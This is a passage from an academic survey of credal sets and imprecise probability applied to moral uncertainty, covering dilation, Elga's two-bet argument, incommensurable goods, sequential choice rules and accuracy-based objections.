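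Giving up numbers does not avoid the problem either. Eva and Stern show that a similar loss of opinion follows from some weak principles for agents who make only comparative judgements, such as being at least as confident in one claim as in another. Such an agent can start out equally confident in heads and tails and be unable to compare them after learning more, whatever they learn. This weakens the case for attributing the problem to credal sets in particular, though an agent with a single prior still satisfies the intuition that learning should never leave someone with fewer opinions.

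Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that better measurement can make dilation fade if the agent's credence is imprecise in Levi's sense, but not if it is indeterminate.

### Uncertainty that was already there

In a discussion published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argues that dilation reveals uncertainty instead of creating it. The exact credence of 0.5 in V hides the agent's ignorance about how V and the adviser's answer are related. Once the agent hears the answer, that ignorance affects the credence in V. A narrow range is therefore not a reliable sign of plentiful evidence, since the credence in V was exact before the answer, when the agent knew less.

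Measuring disagreement across the whole credal set supports Goutis's view of this example. One measure of the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. The spread of a set is the largest distance between any two of its members. Before the adviser speaks, the members differ most on whether the adviser will be right, with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, so the spread is 0.7. After a "yes", the spread is still 0.7, but the members now differ by that much on the value claim V.

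In other cases the spread grows whatever the agent learns, which is called distention. Suppose the credal set contains two distributions over four value hypotheses.

| Distribution | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The spread is 0.1, and the agent is about to learn whether the correct hypothesis is among the first two or the last two. If it is among the first two, the credences in the first hypothesis become 0.33 and 0.50, a spread of 0.17. If it is among the last two, the credences in the third become 0.14 and 0.25, a spread of 0.11. The spread rises in both cases, but no claim about the four hypotheses dilates.

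Dilation and distention can occur together, but neither implies the other. An agent who wants to settle a single question has more reason to worry about dilation. Distention matters more to an agent trying to reduce disagreement across a whole set of value hypotheses, because eliminating half of them can leave more disagreement than before.

### Learning values by asking people

Dilation can arise when an agent doesn't know whether an answer counts for or against the claim. It does not arise if the agent is sure that people's answers have no bearing on which value hypothesis is correct or, in the adviser example, that people are right more often than wrong.

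Asking more people the same question may not help. Suppose ten advisers give independent answers with the same reliability q, and all ten say "yes".

| Range of q | Credence in V after one "yes" | Credence in V after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | below 0.000001 to above 0.999999 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.98 to above 0.999999 |

Unanimity is just as likely if everyone is right 90% of the time as if everyone is wrong 90% of the time, so the agent cannot use it to tell which is the case. The effect of ten unanimous answers depends almost entirely on the lower limit on q. If it is above 0.5, the answers nearly settle the question, but if it is below 0.5, they make the range almost as wide as possible.

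On factual questions, the agent could check the advisers' past answers. Nobody has a list of correct answers to disputed moral questions, but the agent could test advisers on value claims that seem certain, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Suppose an adviser's reliability is either 0.2 or 0.9, and members of the set assign 0.9 a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. After a "yes" about V, credences in V would range from 0.27 to 0.83. If the adviser first answers five test questions correctly, every member's probability for 0.9 rises above 0.99, and a "yes" about V gives a credence of about 0.90 throughout the set. This fails if some members assign probability 1 to a reliability of 0.2, because of inertia: no test answers can change that probability.

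The test also assumes that someone who is reliable on easy moral questions is equally reliable on disputed ones. No answer to the disputed questions can confirm this, just as no behaviour can rule out the perfectly bad planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's work. Assuming that people's answers are more likely to be right than wrong therefore matters more than knowing exactly how reliable they are. A learner that cannot assume this should not use gamma-maximin to decide whether to ask, since the rule could lead it to pay to avoid hearing what people value.

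## Sequences of choices and the charge of irrationality

An agent who uses gamma-maximin may pay to avoid an adviser's answer. Agents with credal sets can also lose out when they learn nothing between choices. Elga bases an argument against credal sets on such a loss.

### Two bets that together guarantee a gain

Someone offers an agent two bets on a coin toss, one straight after the other. The agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and knows from the start that both offers are coming. The agent learns nothing and does not change its mind between the offers. The table gives the payoffs in dollars.

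| Bets accepted | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | −10 | 15 |
| Bet on heads | 15 | −10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If p is the credence in heads, the bet on tails has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and the bet on heads 25p − 10. The bet on tails is favourable when p is below 0.6 and the bet on heads when p is above 0.4, so an agent with a single credence will accept at least one. If the agent instead knows nothing about the coin and has a credence in heads that runs from 0 to 1, E-admissibility permits refusing each bet, as with Levi's pair of gambles, because each refusal is best according to some member of the set. But an agent who refuses both passes up the $5 that the two bets together guarantee.

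Elga's argument runs as follows:

1. A perfectly rational agent who knows the whole arrangement in advance will accept at least one of the bets.
2. If a perfectly rational agent can have a range of credences, some acceptable rule connects the range to what the agent may choose.
3. No such rule is acceptable. Some rules let the agent refuse both bets, some set an exact price for every bet, and some treat choices with the same consequences differently.
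4. A perfectly rational agent therefore has an exact credence in every claim.

The conclusion allows two rational people to form different exact credences from the same evidence. Elga's reason for the first premise is that refusing both bets leaves the agent worse off than accepting both, however the coin lands, and that the agent can see this in advance. Elga has no further argument for anyone who still thinks it rational to refuse both, but asks them to imagine a person who does so and agree that this person has made a mistake. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, notes that the premise doesn't follow from the familiar rule against choosing an option that is certain to be worse than another, because the agent never chooses between both bets and neither. The first decision concerns only the bet on tails, and once the agent has refused it, accepting both is no longer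 possible.

The third premise includes rules that set exact prices, such as pricing every bet at the midpoint of the credence range. If the range is 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 is priced at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support an exact credence is also too thin to support an exact price. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) adds a worse problem, which Sarah Moss identified: the midpoint rule can lead to bets that no rational agent with exact credences would make. For example, an agent who knows nothing about which of three colours will come up has a range of 0 to 1 for each. The midpoint rule prices a $1 ticket on each colour at 50 cents, so the three tickets together cost $1.50 and are certain to return $1.

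### Two projects and two moral views

The same loss can occur when the doubt is about values. Suppose an official must decide in spring whether to turn some farmland into a nature reserve, and in autumn whether to drain a marsh elsewhere to build homes. As before, only human welfare matters under view A, while the survival of other species matters under view B.

| Projects approved | Value under A | Value under B |
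|---|---|---|
| Reserve | −10 | 15 |
| Homes | 15 | −10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

As the credence in A increases from 0.28 to 0.70, the expected value of the reserve falls from 8 to −2.5, and that of the homes rises from −3 to 7.5. The official may refuse the reserve in spring and the homes in autumn, and each refusal is best according to some member of the credal set. Yet doing both projects is better than doing neither under either A or B.

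This version does not require a common scale for the two views, because the comparison between "both" and "neither" is made within each view separately. It does not depend on probabilities either. If the official's reward set contains only A and B, refusing the reserve is best under A and refusing the homes is best under B. The official could therefore still incur the loss even with an exact credence in every factual claim.

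### Small improvements and two-step swaps

Both cases depend on incomplete preferences. When preferences are incomplete, a small improvement to one option may not settle which is preferred, just as the $1 discount didn't for Carr's diner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this feature to answer behaviourists, who deny that choices could ever distinguish indifference from a missing preference.

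Ruth Chang's paper *Hard Choices*, which shares its title with Levi's book, turns the point into an argument about value. Someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie may find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but they may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. The sorbet and the plain pie therefore can't be equally tasty, because if they were, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. Chang chose taste because people are the authority on what tastes better to them, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. She argues instead that such options are on a par, which she treats as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

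An agent with preferences like these can end up with a worse version of what they had without making a forbidden choice. Suppose the agent holds an improved version of option 1, worth 4.1 under A and 0.1 under B. At a credence of 0.28 in A, option 2 is worth 2.88 and the improved option only 1.22, so the agent may swap the improved option for option 2. At a credence of 0.70, ordinary option 1 is worth 2.80 and option 2 only 1.20, so the agent may swap again. The agent now has ordinary option 1, which is worth 0.1 less than the improved version under both views.

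The official takes the same two steps. The official first trades both projects for just the homes by refusing the reserve, then trades the homes for nothing by refusing them too.

If a permissible loss of this kind shows that unsettled credences are irrational, it shows the same of unsettled preferences between goods. A person with exact credences in every claim, but no settled preference between sorbet and pie with or without cream, could swap pie with cream for sorbet, and then sorbet for plain pie. To be safe from such swaps, people would need a complete ranking of careers, friendships and desserts, so no goods could be incommensurable, meaning that nobody can rank them as better, worse or equal.

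Some philosophers accept that rationality requires complete preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends this requirement using cases where an agent with incomplete preferences trades their way to a loss. The parity between credal sets and incommensurable goods therefore doesn't refute Elga, but it makes his conclusion much harder to accept. It also removes one possible motive for accepting that conclusion, because someone who gives up credal sets to avoid such losses is still exposed to them if they think some goods are incommensurable.

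### Hare's two boxes

Incomplete preferences can cause trouble even in a single choice. Hare considers a person in *Take the sugar* (2010) who has no preference between two prizes, even when one is slightly improved. Doody describes Hare's puzzle in *Hard Choices Made Harder* with two closed boxes and two holidays. A fair coin toss determined which box holds a ski holiday and which holds a beach holiday, and the larger box also contains $20.

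| Box | If the coin landed heads | If it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | ski holiday and $20 | beach holiday and $20 |
| Regular | beach holiday | ski holiday |

The larger box offers the same chance of each holiday as the regular box, plus $20. But however the coin landed, the person does not prefer the larger box's contents to the regular box's.

The rules for credal sets and reward sets all favour the larger box. Suppose the ski holiday has the same values as option 1, the beach holiday has the same values as option 2, and the $20 adds 0.1 under both views. The larger box is worth 2.1 under both A and B, while the regular box is worth 2. The larger box is better under every member of the set, so E-admissibility, maximality and gamma-maximin all rule out the regular box.

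The opposing principle, which Doody calls the Never Worse Principle, permits either box. Under this principle, rationality never requires an agent to prefer one option to another if the agent knows they do not prefer the first option's actual outcome to the second's. Doody shows that it conflicts with three other plausible principles. Without the $20, the larger box offers the same prizes with the same chances as the regular box, so the agent should be indifferent between them. Adding $20 improves the larger box whichever way the coin landed, so the agent should then prefer it to the regular box. But under the Never Worse Principle, rationality does not require this preference.

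One argument for the principle is that agents may defer to what they would prefer with full information. Someone who opened both boxes would have no preference, whatever they found inside. This resembles White's argument about the painted coin, where the agent also starts with a definite attitude and is certain to lose it on learning more.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that such deference fails in general. A person who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that they would prefer one of the bets to not betting if they had full information, but it can still be irrational for them to bet.

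They also argue directly for the larger box. If a fair coin decides whether an agent eats an apple or poison, it should not matter to the agent which outcome goes with heads. The same is true of an orange and poison. Suppose the apple, the orange and the poison are instead assigned to three equally likely states. Three exchanges, each between the poison and one of the fruits, can return the poison to its original state with the two fruits reversed. The agent is indifferent to each exchange and so, by transitivity, to all three together. The sure-thing principle lets the agent ignore the state where the poison has not moved, so it should not matter which fruit goes with which side of a coin. The same holds for the two holidays, so the $20 makes the larger box the better choice. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for comparing lotteries by their chances of better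 outcomes when some outcomes are not comparable.

A defender of the Never Worse Principle can reject the sure-thing principle or transitivity. But someone who represents unsettled values with a set of utility functions can't easily reject either, because expected value under every function in the set satisfies both. Representing values this way therefore commits the agent to taking the larger box.

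Taking it does not protect the agent in longer sequences. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) reports that Martin Peterson raised a "weak money pump" against Hare's theory. The argument is weak because the theory permits the losing trades but does not require them. Kaivanto proposes a refinement of the theory that avoids the problem.

### Letting earlier choices constrain later ones

The agent in Elga's case could avoid the loss by letting the first choice affect the second. On one proposal, an agent who makes a choice drops from the credal set every credence that favors a different option. If the official refuses the reserve, only credences in A of at least 0.6 remain, so the homes are worth at least 5 and the official approves them. Elga objects that this changes beliefs without evidence. A person unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain just because they had chosen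 to wear a rain poncho.

The objection is weaker for values if Levi is right that permissible evaluations are neither true nor false. The official could then treat the refusal as a commitment to human welfare without claiming to have discovered anything. But Levi also holds that Sartre's young man can join the Free French forces and remain divided, so for Levi a choice need not settle the chooser's values.

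The official could instead keep the same range of credences, plan to approve the homes after any refusal of the reserve, and then carry out that plan. A related proposal is to assess whole sequences of choices, so that each refusal is permissible but refusing both is not. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Sally considers the bet on heads in two situations. In one she has already refused the bet on tails, and in the other nobody offered her that bet. Each choice has the same consequences in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to choose differently. If breaking a plan doesn't affect anything Sally cares about, Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

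Resolute choice is the view that rational agents sometimes have to carry out plans they would otherwise abandon. Its defenders point out that people who keep their plans can satisfy their desires better, but Gustafsson argues against the view. In the official's case, Elga's objection also depends on what the official cares about. Someone divided between human welfare and other species may want their record as a whole to do justice to both, and would then have a reason, which Sally lacks, to approve the homes. But this concern is a further value that does not come from the credal set.

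Another way to forbid refusing both bets is to treat imprecise credences as vague. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails on this view. One could say, for instance, that every way of making a vague credence exact requires the agent to accept at least one bet, though it is vague which one. An agent who has already refused the first bet still needs to know what this implies about the second.

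### Accepting that the loss is permissible

Levi rejects Elga's first premise. He holds that an agent need not use the same distribution in two separate decisions, and that requiring this would make judgements of probability too rigid over time. Seidenfeld makes a similar point using a remark he had heard attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who will take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld was unsure whether refusing both sides is cowardly, but he held that cowards may be rational.

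This reply distinguishes a theory that permits a loss from one that requires it. E-admissibility allows the official to approve both projects, or to approve one after refusing the other. Bradley and Steele rely on the same distinction when they prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it.

The distinction is a reasonable defence of one pair of decisions, but it is less reassuring over many pairs. Suppose an official faces 100 such pairs and tosses a fair coin to decide on each project. The official will refuse both projects in about 25 of the pairs. Under either view, the official can expect a total value of 250, whereas approving every project would bring 500. A theory that permits each of these decisions does not protect the official against the accumulated loss.

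### Forbidding the loss with gamma-maximin

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend gamma-maximin against Elga's objection. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, shows how the rule works by reasoning backwards from the second bet. For the official, this means working out the autumn decision first. The table gives the lower expectation of each final result.

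| Spring decision | Approve the homes in autumn | Refuse the homes in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the reserve | 5 | −2.5 |
| Refused the reserve | −3 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin recommends approving the homes if the official has approved the reserve, and refusing them if the official has refused it. The official foresees this in spring and so is choosing between approving both projects, with a lower expectation of 5, and refusing both, with a lower expectation of 0. The rule therefore selects approving both.

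The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose the agent would refuse the second project after refusing the first, and so end up with neither. If the agent accepts the first, the second is still available, so the outcome's lower expectation is at least that of doing both. Doing both is better than doing neither under every member of the credal set, so it also has a higher lower expectation. The agent therefore accepts the first project.

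Chandler proved that gamma-maximin forbids refusing both of Elga's bets if the agent knows their own credal set, is certain that it won't change, will remember the first choice and expects to choose rationally at the second. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit refusing both even under these conditions. These rules leave the second choice open, so the agent cannot predict it.

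In the errata, Elga concedes that gamma-maximin escapes the original argument, but points out that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, which is another predictable loss.

Mahtani objects to the backward reasoning itself. Someone unsure whether it will rain in London on a distant date might agree to pay 45 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it does, then refuse the same offer five minutes later without any new evidence. Mahtani takes this instability to be a mark of imprecise credence, and concludes that people with such credences can't predict their second choice. On her account, an adequate rule must allow unstable choices in general but still forbid refusing both bets. She thinks the proposals about plans and sequences have the right form, if they can answer Elga's objections.

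This is a good objection to gamma-maximin as a description of people, because an official torn between two moral views in spring may have no idea what they will decide in autumn. The objection has less force against gamma-maximin as a standard for the perfectly rational agents Elga's argument concerns, because an agent who always followed the rule would know what it would recommend next.

### Planning over a decision tree

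A decision tree shows a sequence of choices and chance events, with a branch for each possible action or outcome. An agent can compare complete plans at the start, or work backwards from the last decisions, keeping only the options they would be willing to choose on reaching each decision. Both methods give the same highest expected value with a single prior, but they can give different answers with a credal set.

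Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, work backwards because the number of complete plans quickly becomes too large to list. At each decision, their algorithm collects the partial plans that survived the tests at later decisions and tests them with one of five rules.

| Rule | What the algorithm calculates for the surviving plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
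| Gamma-maximin | the lower expectation of each plan | one plan |
| Gamma-maximax | the upper expectation of each plan | one plan |
| Interval dominance | whether each plan's upper expectation reaches the highest lower expectation | a set of plans |
| Maximality | for each pair, whether one plan is better under every distribution | a set of plans |
| E-admissibility | for each plan, whether some distribution makes it at least as good as all the others | a set of plans |

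The calculations are harder than for a single decision because a plan's value can contain products of unknown probabilities. If a plan yields a reward only when two uncertain events both occur, with probabilities p and q, its value depends on pq. The algorithm therefore has to solve multilinear programs, which are optimisation problems containing such products. Testing for E-admissibility takes one program per plan and doesn't require listing the distributions in the credal set. Kikuti and colleagues can also permanently discard a partial plan that fails this test, because no E-admissible plan for the whole tree can contain it.

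A complete plan can still be inadmissible when all its parts are admissible. In the official's tree, both autumn choices are admissible whatever happened in spring, so at the spring decision the algorithm compares four complete plans. It removes the plan of refusing both projects, which is worse than approving both under every member of the credal set. It keeps the other three plans, each of which is best for some credences in A. Approving only the reserve is best below 0.4, approving both projects is best from 0.4 to 0.6, and approving only the homes is best above 0.6. The algorithm's answer prevents the loss only if the official keeps to the plan, because an official who refuses the reserve and then considers the homes afresh in autumn is again permitted to refuse them.

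Gamma-maximin can make an agent abandon a plan that the same rule favoured at the start. Kikuti and colleagues give an example, adapted from Seidenfeld, in which the rule accepts a combination of two choices beforehand but rejects the choices later. The lottery that gives option 3 with probability 0.8 and option 2 with probability 0.2 has the same problem. Before the draw, it is worth 2.4 under either view, more than the 2.35 of option 5. After the draw, the agent holds either option 3, whose lower expectation is 2.28, or option 2, whose lower expectation is 1.20. Both are below 2.35, so the agent will swap for option 5 if it is still available. Under gamma-maximin, only an agent who can commit to the result benefits from the lottery, whereas E-admissibility permits the agent to keep whichever option the draw selects.

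## Whether imprecision represents unsettled values better than one distribution

Credal sets can leave several options open, give an agent reason to avoid free evidence and permit losses over a series of choices. Philosophers who defend them despite these costs mostly rely on an argument about evidence. Applied to values, it runs as follows:

1. A credence should be no more definite than the grounds for it.
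2. For some questions of value, the grounds favour no exact number.
3. A single distribution gives every value hypothesis an exact number.
4. A single distribution therefore misrepresents what the agent has grounds to believe about those questions.

Even if the premises are true, a set does better only if the grounds support the set's own limits, which needs a separate argument.

### Matching credence to evidence

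The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three features of a body of evidence. Its weight is the amount of evidence, and its balance is how far it favours one hypothesis over another. It is specific if, for instance, it establishes that a coin's chance of heads is 2/3, and unspecific if it only narrows the chance to between 2/3 and 1.

James Joyce's case for credal sets depends mainly on how specific the evidence is. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) illustrates this with two coins. The agent knows that one is fair, but knows only that the other's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. The evidence is equally balanced for both, so a single credence of 0.5 for each would hide the difference in specificity. Joyce thinks that an agent with a credence of 0.5 for the second coin treats the other chances as if she had some reason to rule them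 out. Elga quotes him as calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

Joyce's charge is too strong as it stands. An agent can reach 0.5 without ruling out any chance from 0.05 to 0.95, by spreading credence evenly over all of them and taking the average. But the even spread is itself an exact opinion, and Joyce can ask what supports it.

Mark Kaplan rejects, even as an ideal, the principle that people should have an exact credence in every hypothesis. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that someone who had such credences would not be "giving evidence its due". Defenders of exact credences think that people lack them only because their computing power and self-knowledge are limited, but Kaplan thinks that a reasoner without those limits should often lack them too.

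The width of a credal set is a less reliable guide to the weight of evidence. Peden (2018) discusses objections to measuring weight by imprecision, and applies the measure to a paradox from Karl Popper. In the paradox, someone has a credence of 0.5 that an unfamiliar coin will land heads, then studies a long record in which half the tosses landed heads. Their credence is still 0.5, although they have learned a great deal. A credal range can show this change by narrowing, but new evidence can also widen a range, which is called dilation.

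The philosopher Scott Sturgeon proposes a matching thesis: exact evidence supports exact credences, and inexact evidence supports inexact ones. Dilation is a problem for this thesis if the thesis concerns only the evidence itself, because seeing a fair coin land heads is exact evidence but can still turn an exact credence into a range. The credence has to match how the evidence bears on the claim, which is much harder to classify as exact or inexact.

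Schoenfield thinks that having a lot of complex evidence is a better reason to doubt that people must have exact credences than having unspecific evidence is. Before the 2016 US presidential election, people knew a great deal about Hillary Clinton's prospects, yet it seems implausible that they ought to have had a credence of 0.63451 that she would win. Moral theories are more like the election than like cases of unspecific evidence, because philosophers have produced many arguments for and against them, and it is hard to say how strongly those arguments together support each theory.

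### What moral arguments can support

Many people who accept an 83% chance that a candidate will win an election would hesitate to accept a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli replies that someone who treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty can give moral theories imprecise probabilities. But Sepielli would also like to know why moral claims have the probabilities they do, whether precise or imprecise.

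Sepielli looks for moral probabilities that people can be wrong about, rather than their actual degrees of confidence, because a Nazi's confidence in a vile moral view does not excuse acting on it. For a coin toss, such a probability rests roughly on the facts that remain after leaving out future events and details too small to observe. Basic moral claims are timeless, and many philosophers think people can know them by reflection alone, so it is unclear which moral facts to leave out. If none are left out, every moral theory has a probability of 0 or 1. Sepielli suggests that some moral facts are harder to know than others, but does not develop the idea.

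His examples nonetheless show how an argument can support a moral claim without proving it. One reason not to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley is the doctrine of double effect, according to which intended harm is worse than merely foreseen harm. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more likely that one ought to push him, but there may be other reasons not to. Similarly, utilitarianism gains some support if simpler theories are more plausible, other things being equal.

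These considerations raise or lower a probability, but none of them determines its exact value. An agent with only such grounds might conclude that neither A nor B is more than twice as likely as the other, which leaves the probability of each anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. The premise that the grounds sometimes support no exact probability is therefore plausible. It isn't certain, because the arguments together might determine one that nobody can work out.

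An agent could try to get a number by giving every hypothesis equal credence, but the result depends on how one divides the hypotheses. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Sophie, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. Non-consequentialism forbids it and hedonistic utilitarianism permits it. Sophie then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, which agree about this case.

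| Method | Credence in non-consequentialism | Credence in utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, two theories | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares, three theories | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sophie's own credences, two theories | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sophie's own credences, three theories | 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.30 |

MacAskill and colleagues use Sophie's credences to criticise My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory one finds most likely. Under that rule, Sophie should kill the one person if she has not yet learned of the distinction, but refrain once she has. Expected value does not change when she learns of it, because her credences in the two forms still add up to 0.60.

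Giving each variant an equal share, by contrast, changes the total credence in utilitarianism. Dividing one view into m variants and its rival into n gives the first a credence of m/(m + n), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. So equal treatment does not support any particular number. Nor does it support a moderate range, because a set with a member for every way of dividing the hypotheses would include every fraction between 0 and 1 and suffer from inertia. An agent needs to judge how plausible the theories are, whether as a number or a range.

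### What a single distribution can record

A defender of the single prior can reply that one distribution already records ignorance in how it responds to evidence. Two distributions can give the same credence but differ in how much the same evidence changes it. Suppose an agent knows that one coin is fair and spreads credence evenly over every possible chance of heads for another. The agent's credence in heads is 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the credence stays at 0.5 for the fair coin and rises to 0.75 for the other.

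MacAskill and colleagues similarly distinguish how certain someone is of a moral judgement from how robust that certainty is. One person may hold strong moral opinions that change with every newspaper they read, while another may start with a low credence that insects have moral rights and keep it as more information comes in.

This is a good reply for most kinds of uncertainty, but it fails for unresolvable value uncertainty, where no evidence changes the ratio of A to B. A credence of 0.5 that rests on nothing is then as stable as one that rests on knowing a coin is fair. The defender could consider how the credence would respond to new arguments instead of new observations, but this helps only with agents who still have arguments to consider. Once an agent has considered every argument they can find, the distribution no longer shows which of its numbers had any support.

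The defender can then deny that this difference should affect what the agent does. Suppose one option is worth 4 if a fair coin lands heads, another is worth 4 if A is correct, and each is worth 0 otherwise. An agent with a single prior and a credence of 0.5 in A is indifferent, because both options have an expected value of 2. An agent with a range around 0.5 who uses gamma-maximin prefers the coin. Anyone who shares the common preferences in Ellsberg's urn will sympathise with that choice, but someone who thinks those preferences irrational has no reason to change their mind because of this example. The argument about evidence concerns what a belief represents, and it doesn't settle whether the difference should affect choice.

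Another argument for one distribution is that an agent unsure which number to use can spread credence over the numbers. When the agent chooses between options, this is equivalent to using the weighted average of those numbers. Levi replied that an agent who assigns such weights has stopped suspending judgement. The agent also needs grounds for the weights. Spreading them evenly over the probabilities from 0.28 to 0.70 gives an average credence in A of 0.49. Spreading them evenly over the corresponding odds of A against B gives 0.55, and over the odds of B against A, 0.43. The agent still has to make an arbitrary choice, now between weightings instead of probabilities. This does no harm in the running example, since option 3 is best at all three averages, but with other options it could determine which is best.

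A single prior also has practical advantages. Carr (2019) points out that exact credences have elegant and well-understood norms for how they fit together, change with evidence and guide preferences. Every rule for making decisions with a credal set gives up something that these norms provide.

### The limits of a set

If an agent's grounds are too thin to support a credence of 0.49, they also seem too thin to support limits of 0.28 and 0.70, so it is not obvious that the agent gains anything by replacing one arbitrary number with two.

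One answer is that the exact limits of a set matter less than the exact value of a single credence. If the upper limit is between 0.667 and 0.75, options 1, 2 and 3 remain the E-admissible options for any lower limit below 0.40. But a single credence of 0.49 could also move anywhere between 0.40 and 0.667 without changing the choice of option 3, so sets are not generally less sensitive. They differ at the crossing points, because an agent whose single credence drops below 0.40 must switch from option 3 to option 2, whereas raising a set's upper limit above 0.75 makes option 6 permissible without ruling out any option that was already permissible. Gamma-maximin loses this advantage, since moving the lower limit past 0.35 makes the agent switch from option 5 to option 3.

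Another answer is that no agent's limits are sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes unspecific beliefs, such as a definite range, from indeterminate ones, and suggests that definite ranges are rarer. If so, a range with exact ends is a simplification. Defenders of the single prior can say the same about their number, so the question is which simplification misleads less. A credence of 0.49 in A implies that the agent finds B more likely. The range from 0.28 to 0.70 avoids that false implication, but it falsely implies that the agent finds 0.28 acceptable and 0.27 not. For someone who cannot compare two moral views, the false comparison is the more serious error.

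### Accuracy

Joyce believes that accuracy, or closeness to the truth, is the source of all rules of evidence, and that unspecific evidence requires imprecise credences. Schoenfield argues that these two beliefs conflict.

Schoenfield's first result concerns measures that score a belief state from 0 to 1. Suppose a single credence p in the correct view scores 1 − (1 − p)², and the range from 0.28 to 0.70 scores 0.74 if A is correct. Scores for single credences vary continuously from 0 to 1, so some single credence must also score 0.74 if A is correct. Here it is a credence of about 0.49 in A, which scores 0.76 if B is correct. Schoenfield assumes that neither state may be at least as accurate as the other in both cases and more accurate in one, since on Joyce's view some evidence requires each of them. The range must therefore also score 0.76 if B is correct, because any other score would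 give one state this advantage. The two states are then equally accurate whichever view is correct, so an interest in accuracy cannot require the range.

A critic might object to giving imprecise beliefs exact accuracy scores. Schoenfield's second result does not require exact scores, but it covers only ranges centred on 0.5, such as 0.05 to 0.95. Such a range treats both sides of the question alike, as does a credence of 0.5, so each is equally accurate whichever side is correct. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 in one case, it would be more accurate in both, which the result still assumes is impossible.

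The result is also awkward for cases of known chance, because if the range is never less accurate than 0.5, accuracy cannot require a credence of 0.5 even for a coin the agent knows to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that people who derive all norms from accuracy, and who want to match credences to known chances, should deny that evidence even permits imprecise credences.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also argue, in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), that Joyce's two commitments are incompatible. They generalise a 2012 theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if each belief state, judged by its own probabilities, has a better expected score than any other. Without such a rule, agents who care only about accuracy can lack a reason to keep their imprecise beliefs.

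Defenders of sets can accept Schoenfield's results and still hold that rationality requires more than the pursuit of accuracy, a possibility she leaves open. They can also point out that her results don't help an agent choose a number, because the single credence that matches the range from 0.28 to 0.70 depends on the accuracy measure, and the agent may have no reason to use one measure over another. But if value hypotheses are true or false, her results do mean that replacing a single prior with a set does not bring an agent closer to the truth about them.

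Schoenfield also doubts that sets of distributions describe real states of mind. Philosophers disagree about how someone in such a state would act, so it is hard to say what being in one amounts to. Schoenfield suggests instead that it may be indeterminate which attitude a person has. This view would avoid assigning people exact credences without treating the set as another definite attitude.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

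MacAskill and colleagues defend a version of the single-prior approach for moral theories. They define an option's choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and hold that agents who can compare choiceworthiness across theories should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Their main argument is that moral and factual uncertainty call for the same treatment. Whether a claim is necessary or contingent, or biological or not, does not affect how to act when uncertain about it, so it would be odd if only moral claims needed a different rule. On this view, the choice between one distribution and many should not depend on whether the uncertainty is about facts or values.

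In their introduction, they say that nothing depends on the exact numbers and that imprecise credences would serve equally well. They qualify this in a later note, saying that agents with imprecise credences in moral theories would have to depart from maximising expected choiceworthiness, just as they would with imprecise credences about facts. The two remarks are compatible only where every member of the credal set leads to the same choice.

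One of their cases shows that this can happen. Susan can give a medicine to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them, and she has a credence of 0.5 that the chimpanzee's welfare matters significantly. Splitting the medicine is slightly wrong whether or not it does, and each of the other options is extremely wrong under one of the two views. If an extreme wrong counts as −100 and a slight one as −5 under both views, splitting is best at every credence from 0.05 to 0.95. A credal range from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore gives the same answer as a credence of 0.5.

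The case is less favourable to a reward set containing only the two views, because V-admissibility then forbids splitting the medicine, which is not best under either view. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such cases refute any rule that permits an option only if it is best according to some theory the agent finds credible. Levi's weighted mixtures avoid the objection because splitting is best under most of them.

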